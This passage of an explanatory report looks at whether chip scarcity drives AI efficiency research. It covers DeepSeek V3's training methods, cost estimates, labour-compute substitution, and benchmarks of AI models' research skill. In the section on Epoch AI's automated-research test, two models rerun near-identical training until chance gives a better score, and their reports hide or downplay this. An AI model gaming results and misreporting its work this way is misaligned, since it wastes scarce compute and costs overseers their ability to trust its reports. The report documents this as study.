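Here F′ is the gain from one more unit of effective compute. A better method raises A, so each chip does more, but F′ usually falls because the gains diminish. If the value of the work grows with the square root of effective compute, doubling A makes an extra chip worth 41 percent more, and scarcity would discourage work on efficiency. But if a team only wants to match a rival's existing model, doubling A may let it reach that target with the chips it already has, after which an extra chip is worth almost nothing to it.

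Scarcity should therefore improve efficiency most at teams with a fixed target and least at teams trying to build the best model they can. Acemoglu's result is about a whole economy, so it is only a rough guide to a single lab, but it fits the best-known cases. DeepSeek was catching up with American labs, and Nvidia, as Goldman notes, isn't trying to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

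DeepSeek trained its language model V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, describes how the two chips differ. An H800 exchanges data with the other GPUs in its server at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for an H100. It is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for some scientific computing but not for language models. It has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 and the same speed in the number formats used for training.

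DeepSeek was short of chips as well as fast links. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand.

The biggest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through every parameter. In most of V3's layers the parameters form 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta.

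This saving in arithmetic creates a lot of network traffic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company spread the experts over eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers and back in layer after layer. Without changes, the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to sending each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and faster links inside the server then pass it to the right GPUs.

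DeepSeek also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that carries out most of the remaining communication during computation. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch of data with the backward pass of another, so the GPUs can compute on one while the other is in transit. Without this overlap, the run might have taken up to twice as long. In exchange, DeepSeek had to keep two copies of the parameters in memory and set aside 20 processing units on each GPU for moving data.

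Engineers often use tensor parallelism, which splits each multiplication among the GPUs of a server, but the GPUs must then constantly exchange partial results. Zhao and colleagues avoided this technique in training because the H800's slower links between GPUs made it inefficient. Without it, DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere, for instance by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

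Most of V3's multiplications use 8-bit numbers, which in theory makes them twice as fast as in the usual 16-bit format. Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can ruin the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. DeepSeek limited this effect by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time. It also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision while adding up the products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so it moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25 percent of its value with 16-bit training.

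The last main method saves memory when the model is running. For every earlier token in a conversation, a language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to write each new token. V3 instead stores a short compressed list and rebuilds the keys and values from it. The compressed list takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the keys and values in Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so many more users can share a chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) states that this method can reduce the memory needed for keys and values by up to 93.3 percent.

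### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reports that the main training of V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or just under two months on its cluster. Training it to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and training it to follow instructions, the final stage, took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, or about $8.2 million at the H100 rent of late November 2026.

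These numbers are plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, the main run needed 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39 percent of the GPUs' 16-bit peak speed. That is a little better than the 35 percent a competent team can expect, and modest given that much of the work ran in the faster 8-bit format. Most of the saving therefore came from doing less arithmetic. Training a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on the same data at the same speed would have taken about 26 million GPU-hours, or $52 million.

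The $5.576 million is the cost of the final run and, according to the technical report, excludes earlier research and trial runs. If final runs took about the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind a run of this cost would come to between $25 million and $45 million, excluding salaries. The $5.576 million also omits the cost of training a DeepSeek model from the R1 series, whose reasoning V3 was trained to imitate in its final stage. It is also based on a rental price, which is a poor guide to the cost of owning a cluster. At the $30,000 or more that Goldman gives as the price of an Nvidia GPU in 2026, 2,048 of them would cost over $60 million.

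The widely quoted figure supports the narrow claim that a good team could train a model close to the leading ones of late 2024 with about two thousand restricted chips, but it isn't an estimate of what it costs to build a lab that could produce V3.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has since worked mostly on reducing the computation and memory that models need for very long inputs. AI agents produce such inputs because they keep rereading their instructions, files and earlier steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million-token input, the V4-Pro model needs 27 percent of the arithmetic and 10 percent of the stored keys and values that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind that of the best models.

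The company went further in September with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads, because most input tokens skip most of the computation in the upper half of the network. Groups of layers share one set of keys and values, stored as 4-bit numbers. Together these changes cut the main store of keys and values to 890 bytes per token. A million tokens take less than a gigabyte, compared with the 70 gigabytes V3's method would need. The new model also keeps a small separate store for the most recent tokens.

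DeepSeek cites the strain on high-bandwidth memory and solid-state storage as a reason for this work. Both had become scarce, so the research fits Hicks's prediction that invention tends to reduce the use of resources that have become relatively expensive. But DeepSeek was already compressing keys and values in V2, the model before V3, when memory was much less scarce than in 2026. DeepSeek's stated aim is to make agents cheap enough for wide use, which a company with plenty of chips might want just as much.

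### Whether scarcity caused these methods

Almost everything in DeepSeek's V3 would also have helped on H100s. The two chips have the same memory and the same 8-bit circuits, and using fewer operations per token saves money on any hardware. Some of the work, though, only made up for the H800's slower links between GPUs. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of them, and they probably made DualPipe more urgent. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4 and reorganised how it divides the work among GPUs, which suggests that the limit was a workaround for one arrangement of machines.

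Many of the ideas in V3 also came from elsewhere. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 methods used in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. Even that may overstate DeepSeek's share, since developers tend to cite their own work. Google, which had plenty of its own chips, was training very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time before V3, though Zhao and colleagues say no large open model had used it until then. Scarcity may explain why DeepSeek spent months making a known idea work at full size, even if it didn't produce the idea.

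Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a reason to expect scarcity to make research teams more efficient. A lab with little compute has much to gain from a risky method that might save a lot of it. A lab whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more compute if the method fails, so it may stick to familiar methods. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

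Well-supplied labs also have strong reasons to save compute. A method that cut research compute by 10 percent would have saved Anthropic about $410 million in 2025, and MiniMax about $14 million over a similar period. According to a commentary in The Wire China, leading American companies constantly optimise within fixed budgets and produce small, cheap models as a result, while scarcity restricts the experiments through which researchers find better methods. The argument that scarcity makes teams more efficient has to rest on labs that can't buy more chips at the market price. A saved GPU-hour is worth more than its rent to these labs, so they may put a larger share of their effort into saving compute.

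Catanzaro's account fits this description well, but nobody knows what Nemotron would look like with the GPUs he asked for. Nvidia builds these models to keep developers on its hardware and software, and models that run cheaply would serve that purpose however many GPUs the team had. Nemotron had also been gaining support inside the company for about six months when Catanzaro spoke in April 2026, so the team's GPU limits may have been loosening during some of this work.

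The broadest evidence comes from Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization" and "low memory", and compared the number of matching papers by authors in China and the United States. After the American chip controls of October 2022, the Chinese count rose relative to the American one in areas such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

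The finding by Jin and colleagues is an association, as they acknowledge. They counted papers instead of measuring the papers' share of each country's AI research, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. Their data also start only three quarters before the controls, too short a period to show whether the Chinese count was already rising. And a count of papers can't show whether the methods in them saved much compute.

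### What a fair test would need

Showing that scarcity caused an innovation would require comparing two groups of similar teams, only one of which lost access to chips, for a reason unrelated to its research plans. The comparison would need to include how much compute each group's new methods saved on the same hardware, and what else each group discovered. If it left out the other discoveries, a group that had only shifted effort from other research to efficiency would appear to have innovated more.

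*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for an earlier American rule. In 2006 the US government planned to restrict the sale to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, but it removed 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the goods that were removed. The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods fell by more than half. Relative to the other firms, their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent.

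Patents rose by 65.1 percent in technologies related to the restricted goods and by 41.6 percent in other technologies, so these firms did not simply shift effort between fields. This is good evidence that losing an input can increase total research, although patent applications are a poor guide to quality. The two groups of goods also differed somewhat, since officials had considered military value and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere.

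It is doubtful that the result carries over to AI labs. A manufacturer that loses an imported component can often continue its research without it. An AI lab needs the scarce chips for the research itself, so a shortage gives it more reason to look for efficient methods but less ability to test them. Barnett expects researchers in that position to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to methods that need less compute to develop. The net effect depends on how much compute it takes to discover a good method.

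DeepSeek can't provide the missing comparison because it was founded in 2023, after the controls began. A large lab could provide one by randomly assigning GPU limits to similar teams for a year. The easing in late 2026 may also help. If scarcity drives efficiency research, small teams whose GPU rental prices have fallen should gradually do less of it than teams that still can't find a large cluster.

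### The rebound effect

Efficient methods may do little to relieve the shortage. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, or more generally the rebound effect. Catanzaro told Goldman that it applies to GPUs, because people find "all sorts of new ways to use a thing" once it becomes more efficient. Efficiency therefore helps Nvidia's business by increasing demand for its GPUs.

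Whether total use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a method divides the compute per task by k, the price per task falls in proportion, and each 1 percent cut in price brings about ε percent more use. Then:

total compute after ÷ total compute before = k^(ε − 1)

When each task needs less compute, total demand for chips grows only if ε is above 1. If the compute per task halves and ε is 1.5, people run 2.8 times as many tasks and total compute rises by 41 percent. If ε is 0.5, they run 41 percent more tasks and total compute falls by 29 percent.

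DeepSeek similarly trained a more efficient model on so much more data that its total training compute rose. V4.1-Flash uses less than half as many parameters per token as V3, but DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its main training run took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 30 percent more than V3's.

Cheap models also make new kinds of research affordable. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents worked on computer models of cells. The agents used 75.1 billion tokens on DeepSeek's models, which cost about $3,300. The cost was low because 98 percent of those tokens were text the models had already processed and stored, for which DeepSeek charges very little. At V4-Pro's prices for unstored input, the same tokens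 would have cost between about $50,000 and $99,000, depending on the time of day. The project also used 2,020 GPU-hours, so cheap agents created demand for chips beyond those they ran on, though a single project can't show that demand for chips rose overall.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's tokens became cheaper and B200 rental prices rose. These changes are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one. Competition may have forced the price cut, and a memory shortage may have raised rental prices.

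Hanlon found a clearer case in the cotton market. As mills turned to Indian cotton during the war, it at first became much cheaper relative to American cotton. From late 1862, as the new machines came into use, its relative price climbed back to the pre-war level, although it was still far more plentiful relative to American cotton than before the war. Hardly anyone designed machines for Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which stayed relatively cheap.

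The same could happen with chips as engineers learn to use them more efficiently. A team that halves the compute each experiment needs can run twice as many experiments at today's rents. If most other teams do the same and respond by running many more experiments, rents will rise and cancel part of the gain. Teams that haven't adopted the method will then be able to afford fewer experiments than before.

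## The view that better researchers and ideas can make up for missing chips

A team short of chips can also run fewer, better-chosen experiments. This takes what AI researchers call research taste, a sense of which problems are worth working on, which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TastyBench*, which tries to measure taste in language models, describes it as a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

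Better judgement could save a lot of computing time. The team with 1,000 H100s described earlier spent 720,000 GPU-hours in a month testing 300 ideas, twice moving the best tenth on to larger tests. If its researchers could rule out two thirds of the ideas on paper without losing a good one, testing the rest would take 240,000 GPU-hours. They could save more by stopping hopeless runs early or learning to trust smaller tests. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into three factors, of which chips directly increase only the first: how many experiments a team runs, how much it learns from each, and how well it chooses them.

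Much of the argument for this view concerns AI systems that do research. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and Daniel Eth have studied whether AI systems could keep speeding up the improvement of AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends heavily on whether more or better researchers can make up for the chips a growing lab would otherwise add. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite Davidson's summary of the debate and describe how labour might replace compute. Researchers could generate better ideas, design experiments more carefully and use small runs to plan large ones.

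*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* states the extreme form of this view: "With enough research taste, you don’t need to do experiments at all". A good enough researcher would infer the next design from experiments that others had already run. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea with a lot of compute, however good it looks in theory.

### The elasticity of substitution

How far labour can replace compute depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

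F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, and L is cognitive labour, from people or from AI systems that can do the same work. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero or higher. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will raise its compute per researcher by about σ percent. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

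Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, so that γ is 0.5, and a lab starts with one unit of each. Its research effort is then 1 at any elasticity. The lab now multiplies its labour by ten and keeps the same chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, both kinds of exponent equal −1, and the formula reduces to:

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Adding labour shrinks the second term, but the first stays at 0.5, so effort can never more than double. The same calculation at other elasticities gives very different results:

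| Elasticity σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Labour needed to offset losing half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | approaches 2 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | 2 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit | 1.6 times |

The last column matters most to a lab short of chips. At an elasticity of 1, a lab can make up for losing half its chips by doubling its research staff. At 0.5, even an unlimited staff would only bring the lab close to where it was before. Discoveries may also increase more slowly than research effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easiest ideas first.

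Forecasters often take their value for σ from other research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, based on an Epoch AI model of how automation would affect the economy. With equal weights, unlimited labour would raise effort about threefold at 0.61 and almost thirtyfold at 0.83. Such models rely on estimates of how capital replaces labour across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to an AI lab. Tadepalli's model also counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments.

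### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 firm-years of data (one firm-year is one firm in one year) on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If labs minimise their costs, the production function implies that:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The elasticity is therefore the slope of the line relating compute per employee to relative prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over these years, and labs used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

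Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with a lab's largest models. It replaces K with E, the number of near-frontier experiments the lab can run:

E = x × K / T

T is the lab's training compute, and x measures how much its researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity, σ, of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

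In this invented example, the same spending supports both answers. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages, and a lab responds by using six times as much of it per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 2.58. But suppose the lab's largest training run has also grown sixfold. Each near-frontier experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages, yet the lab runs as many per researcher as before, which implies an elasticity of zero.

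The better way to count compute depends on whether small experiments remain a reliable guide as models grow. If they do, raw compute is the right measure and labour can replace much of it. If each new generation of models needs larger experiments, the second measure is closer to the truth.

### Problems with the data

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every firm in every year. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 cost about nine times as much as its final runs. But both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would be the same with any constant ratio, so using nine instead of a third would not change them.

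The estimate of 2.58 is too low if labs gave a growing share of their compute to experiments as compute became cheaper, and too high if they gave a shrinking share.

The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at one value for all labs and all years. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". When K is always a third of T, the calculation tests whether labs with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when wages were high relative to compute prices. They didn't noticeably do so, but that is weak evidence that a lack of experiments limits research.

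The other data are rough too. The headcounts include people who do no research. The wage figures come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from sources such as job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. When a lab released no major model in a year, they assumed its training compute stayed the same.

They repeated the analysis in several ways. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and labour weak complements. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

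The method also assumes that labs could buy all the compute they wanted at the rental price, which was often untrue in 2023. For a lab waiting for chips, compute per employee depends on how long it waits as well as the price.

### More researchers or better ones

Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as alike, but the case for talent is mostly about the quality of researchers. Tadepalli criticises standard models for the same simplification, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Whitfill and Wu also hold x constant, although supporters of this view see learning more from small experiments as one of the main skills of good researchers. Researchers who can learn as much from runs a tenth of the size raise x tenfold.

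The production function can include this skill if taste has its own symbol, τ, and multiplies compute:

research effort = F(τ × K, L)

Doubling taste then has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. If a lab loses half its chips, researchers with twice the taste restore its research effort. This holds even at an elasticity of 0.5, where adding any number of ordinary researchers would not be enough. A low elasticity is therefore a strong argument against replacing chips with more people, but a much weaker one against replacing them with better people.

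However, good judgement is worth most to the labs with the most chips. At the late November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $26 million a year. A researcher whose choices make those chips 20 percent more productive saves the team about $5 million a year. The same person would save a team with ten H100s about $50,000. Labs with more chips can therefore outbid labs with fewer for talent. Researchers also develop judgement partly by watching experiments succeed and fail, and a team short of chips runs fewer experiments.

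### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute AI models save through their choice of experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, on problems such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The model then designs its next experiment and continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

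Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the experts' GPU time to reach the same result. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, but a lab short of chips can benefit from reaching the same result sooner.

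On small, well-defined problems, such a lab could let a good model choose the experiments and expect to save GPU time. It is less clear that the lab could manage with fewer GPUs. Each TasteVal run used one GPU and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. Labs usually run many experiments at once, so they have fewer chances to learn from one result before starting the next experiment.

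The tasks also came with a fast and reliable score, which researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, and the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

The multiplier also leaves out the chips that run the AI models. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282. Renting an H100 for 40 hours, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, accounts for $100 of this. The AI models, including the coding agent, therefore cost about $180, which is enough to rent an H100 for another 70 hours. Some of that $180 is profit, and human experts need the coding agent too, but on experiments this small the models may use as much hardware as they save.

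A test of 10^23 FLOP takes about 80,000 GPU-hours, and the same amount of thinking would use almost no compute by comparison. AI judgement could therefore save the most chips on large experiments, but TasteVal did not include any.

Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, and it began to write down predictions and set conditions for stopping a run. It used experimental compute about 38 percent more efficiently, but total cost rose 53 percent, and the confidence interval for the efficiency gain included zero. If the gain is real, a lab can replace some experimental compute with inference compute, but it needs chips for both.

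They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test, since models would have to predict results well to make experiments unnecessary. Guessing that each score will equal the previous one gives a baseline error, and random variation between runs sets a lower limit on the error. The best models' error was about halfway between the two. A lab could use such predictions to skip some experiments, but it would still have to run many.

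Models were also bad at judging whether small improvements were real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. A team that mistakes random variation for progress can waste GPU-hours on larger tests of an idea that never worked.

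### Epoch AI's test of automated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

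Sol achieved at most 35 percent of the human method's gain, and only 15 percent after Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out. In a lab short of chips, such reruns use scarce GPU time, and researchers then have to check every claimed improvement before building on it.

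Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still failed to match it. This suggests that models can have trouble making an idea work even when they know it. Epoch AI has so far used only one human invention for comparison, so the exact percentages may not hold for other research problems.

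The results of TasteVal and Epoch AI's test conflict less than they first appear to. TasteVal gives a model a fixed problem and a clear score, and a model can do well by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model examine 540 final submissions for new ideas, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, at least within 40 GPU-hours, and 72 percent of their submissions combined published methods.

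Other tests found similar limits. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran research agents without internet access and found that the agents' best results used ingredients similar to those already in the literature. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

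TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of research problem. Anthropic built a separate benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77 percent of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

A lab short of chips can now use AI models to get more from known methods, but it still depends on people to develop new methods and choose what to study. This may change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

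### What spending shares reveal

Labs' budgets offer another kind of evidence. The spending shares that Cunningham and colleagues use to weight each input rest on the point made earlier, that a lab free to buy what it wants adjusts its budget until an extra dollar achieves the same everywhere. Suppose such a lab spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers. For this lab, 1 percent more compute costs $600,000 and 1 percent more labour costs $400,000. Since each dollar has the same effect, the extra compute adds one and a half times as much research effort as the extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that 1 percent more of both inputs raises effort by 1 percent. Compute must then contribute 0.6 percent and labour 0.4 percent, the same proportions as their shares of spending:

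spending share of an input = percentage rise in effort from 1 percent more of that input

This is true only for small changes, and if managers misjudge how useful chips are, the shares reflect that mistake. A share of 60 percent also can't show what happens when a lab loses half its chips, because each input's effect depends on the mix. After the tenfold increase in labour in the earlier example, 1 percent more compute raises effort by 0.91 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 0.5 percent at 1, and by only 0.2 percent at 2.58.

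Changes in the shares over time are therefore more informative. As AI makes research labour cheaper, labs will spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments if labour and experiments are complements, and a growing share on AI labour if they are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which is consistent with substitution. But the share must have started at 1 percent or less, and the coding agents may have replaced human programming rather than experiments.

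### An experiment that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the two earlier estimates of σ inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

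Doubling labour is probably too small a change to show how easily it can replace compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice the labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 1.41 at 1, and by 1.47 at 2.58. Research output is hard to measure, so few labs could tell these results apart. Ten times the labour multiplies effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 at the same elasticities, which should be easier to distinguish. A lab could give a team ten times as much AI labour almost at once, whereas hiring ten times as many people would take years.

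A good experiment would also separate the effect of more labour from that of better labour. Some teams would get extra copies of the same AI model and others would get a stronger model, with the same number of GPU-hours for every team's experiments. The lab would then have to test each team's best methods in a large training run, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates make different assumptions about whether research needs experiments of that size. These tests would take a lot of compute, so the experiment is hardest to justify when chips are scarce.

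## Which organisations can run which experiments

Few organisations could run an experiment like that one. Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that a typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. This gap puts some experiments out of reach for almost everyone, but it hardly matters for experiments that need very little compute.

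### From one GPU to a frontier cluster

The table shows how much work different amounts of hardware can do in 30 days at 35 percent utilisation.

| Hardware | FLOP in 30 days | Experiments within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 9 × 10^20 | Fine-tuning, studies of existing models, one small pretraining run |
| Four H100s | 3.6 × 10^21 | Repeated small pretraining tests |
| 1,100 H100s | 10^24 | Tests of how results change with scale |
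| 4,000 B200s | 8 × 10^24 | Most of one frontier rehearsal |
| 50,000 H100s | 4.5 × 10^25 | Several frontier rehearsals, or nearly half of a final run |

A researcher with one GPU can fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new data. At 16 bytes of training memory per parameter, even a 7-billion-parameter model is too big for one H100. Researchers usually get round this by leaving the original parameters fixed, at two bytes each, and training a small set of extra ones. The model then takes up 14 gigabytes, and training on 100 million tokens takes less than four hours. The same GPU could pretrain a billion-parameter model (train it from scratch) on 20 billion tokens in four days.

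A group with four H100s could do that pretraining run in a day, or compare two designs at 10^21 FLOP each in 17 days. Testing whether an improvement lasts as models grow is harder. Training models with and without a change at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP takes eight runs and about 17,800 GPU-hours, or six months on four GPUs. Leaving out the largest size cuts this to under three weeks, but the group then can't tell whether the improvement lasts at 10^22 FLOP.

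On 1,100 H100s, all eight runs would take 16 hours. Harvard's Kempner Institute has a cluster of about that many GPUs, one of the strongest at any university, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The institute's affiliates have priority in using it. A start-up with a cluster this size can test ideas at 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek trained V3 on twice as many chips.

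The next step up is Horizon, a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Its 4,000 Blackwell GPUs were running by July 2026, according to the Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). If they are about as fast as B200s, Horizon could finish a 10^25 FLOP rehearsal in about five weeks. During that time, all its other users, including teams that model galaxies and earthquakes, would have to stop work.

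A frontier lab can do the same trial run in a week on 50,000 H100s. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and half of the compute it had at the end of that year was enough for 17 clusters of this size.

### The compute of the leading labs

The most recent estimates, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), cover all the compute a lab used in December 2025, including inference for customers.

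| Lab | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI, developer of Grok | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of peak arithmetic speed, so these totals include chips that Nvidia does not make. Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at a single site in Indiana, and Google designs its own accelerators.

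The estimate for OpenAI is fairly well grounded because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and outsiders have to guess how many are used for cloud customers or Instagram's recommendations. Google's DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

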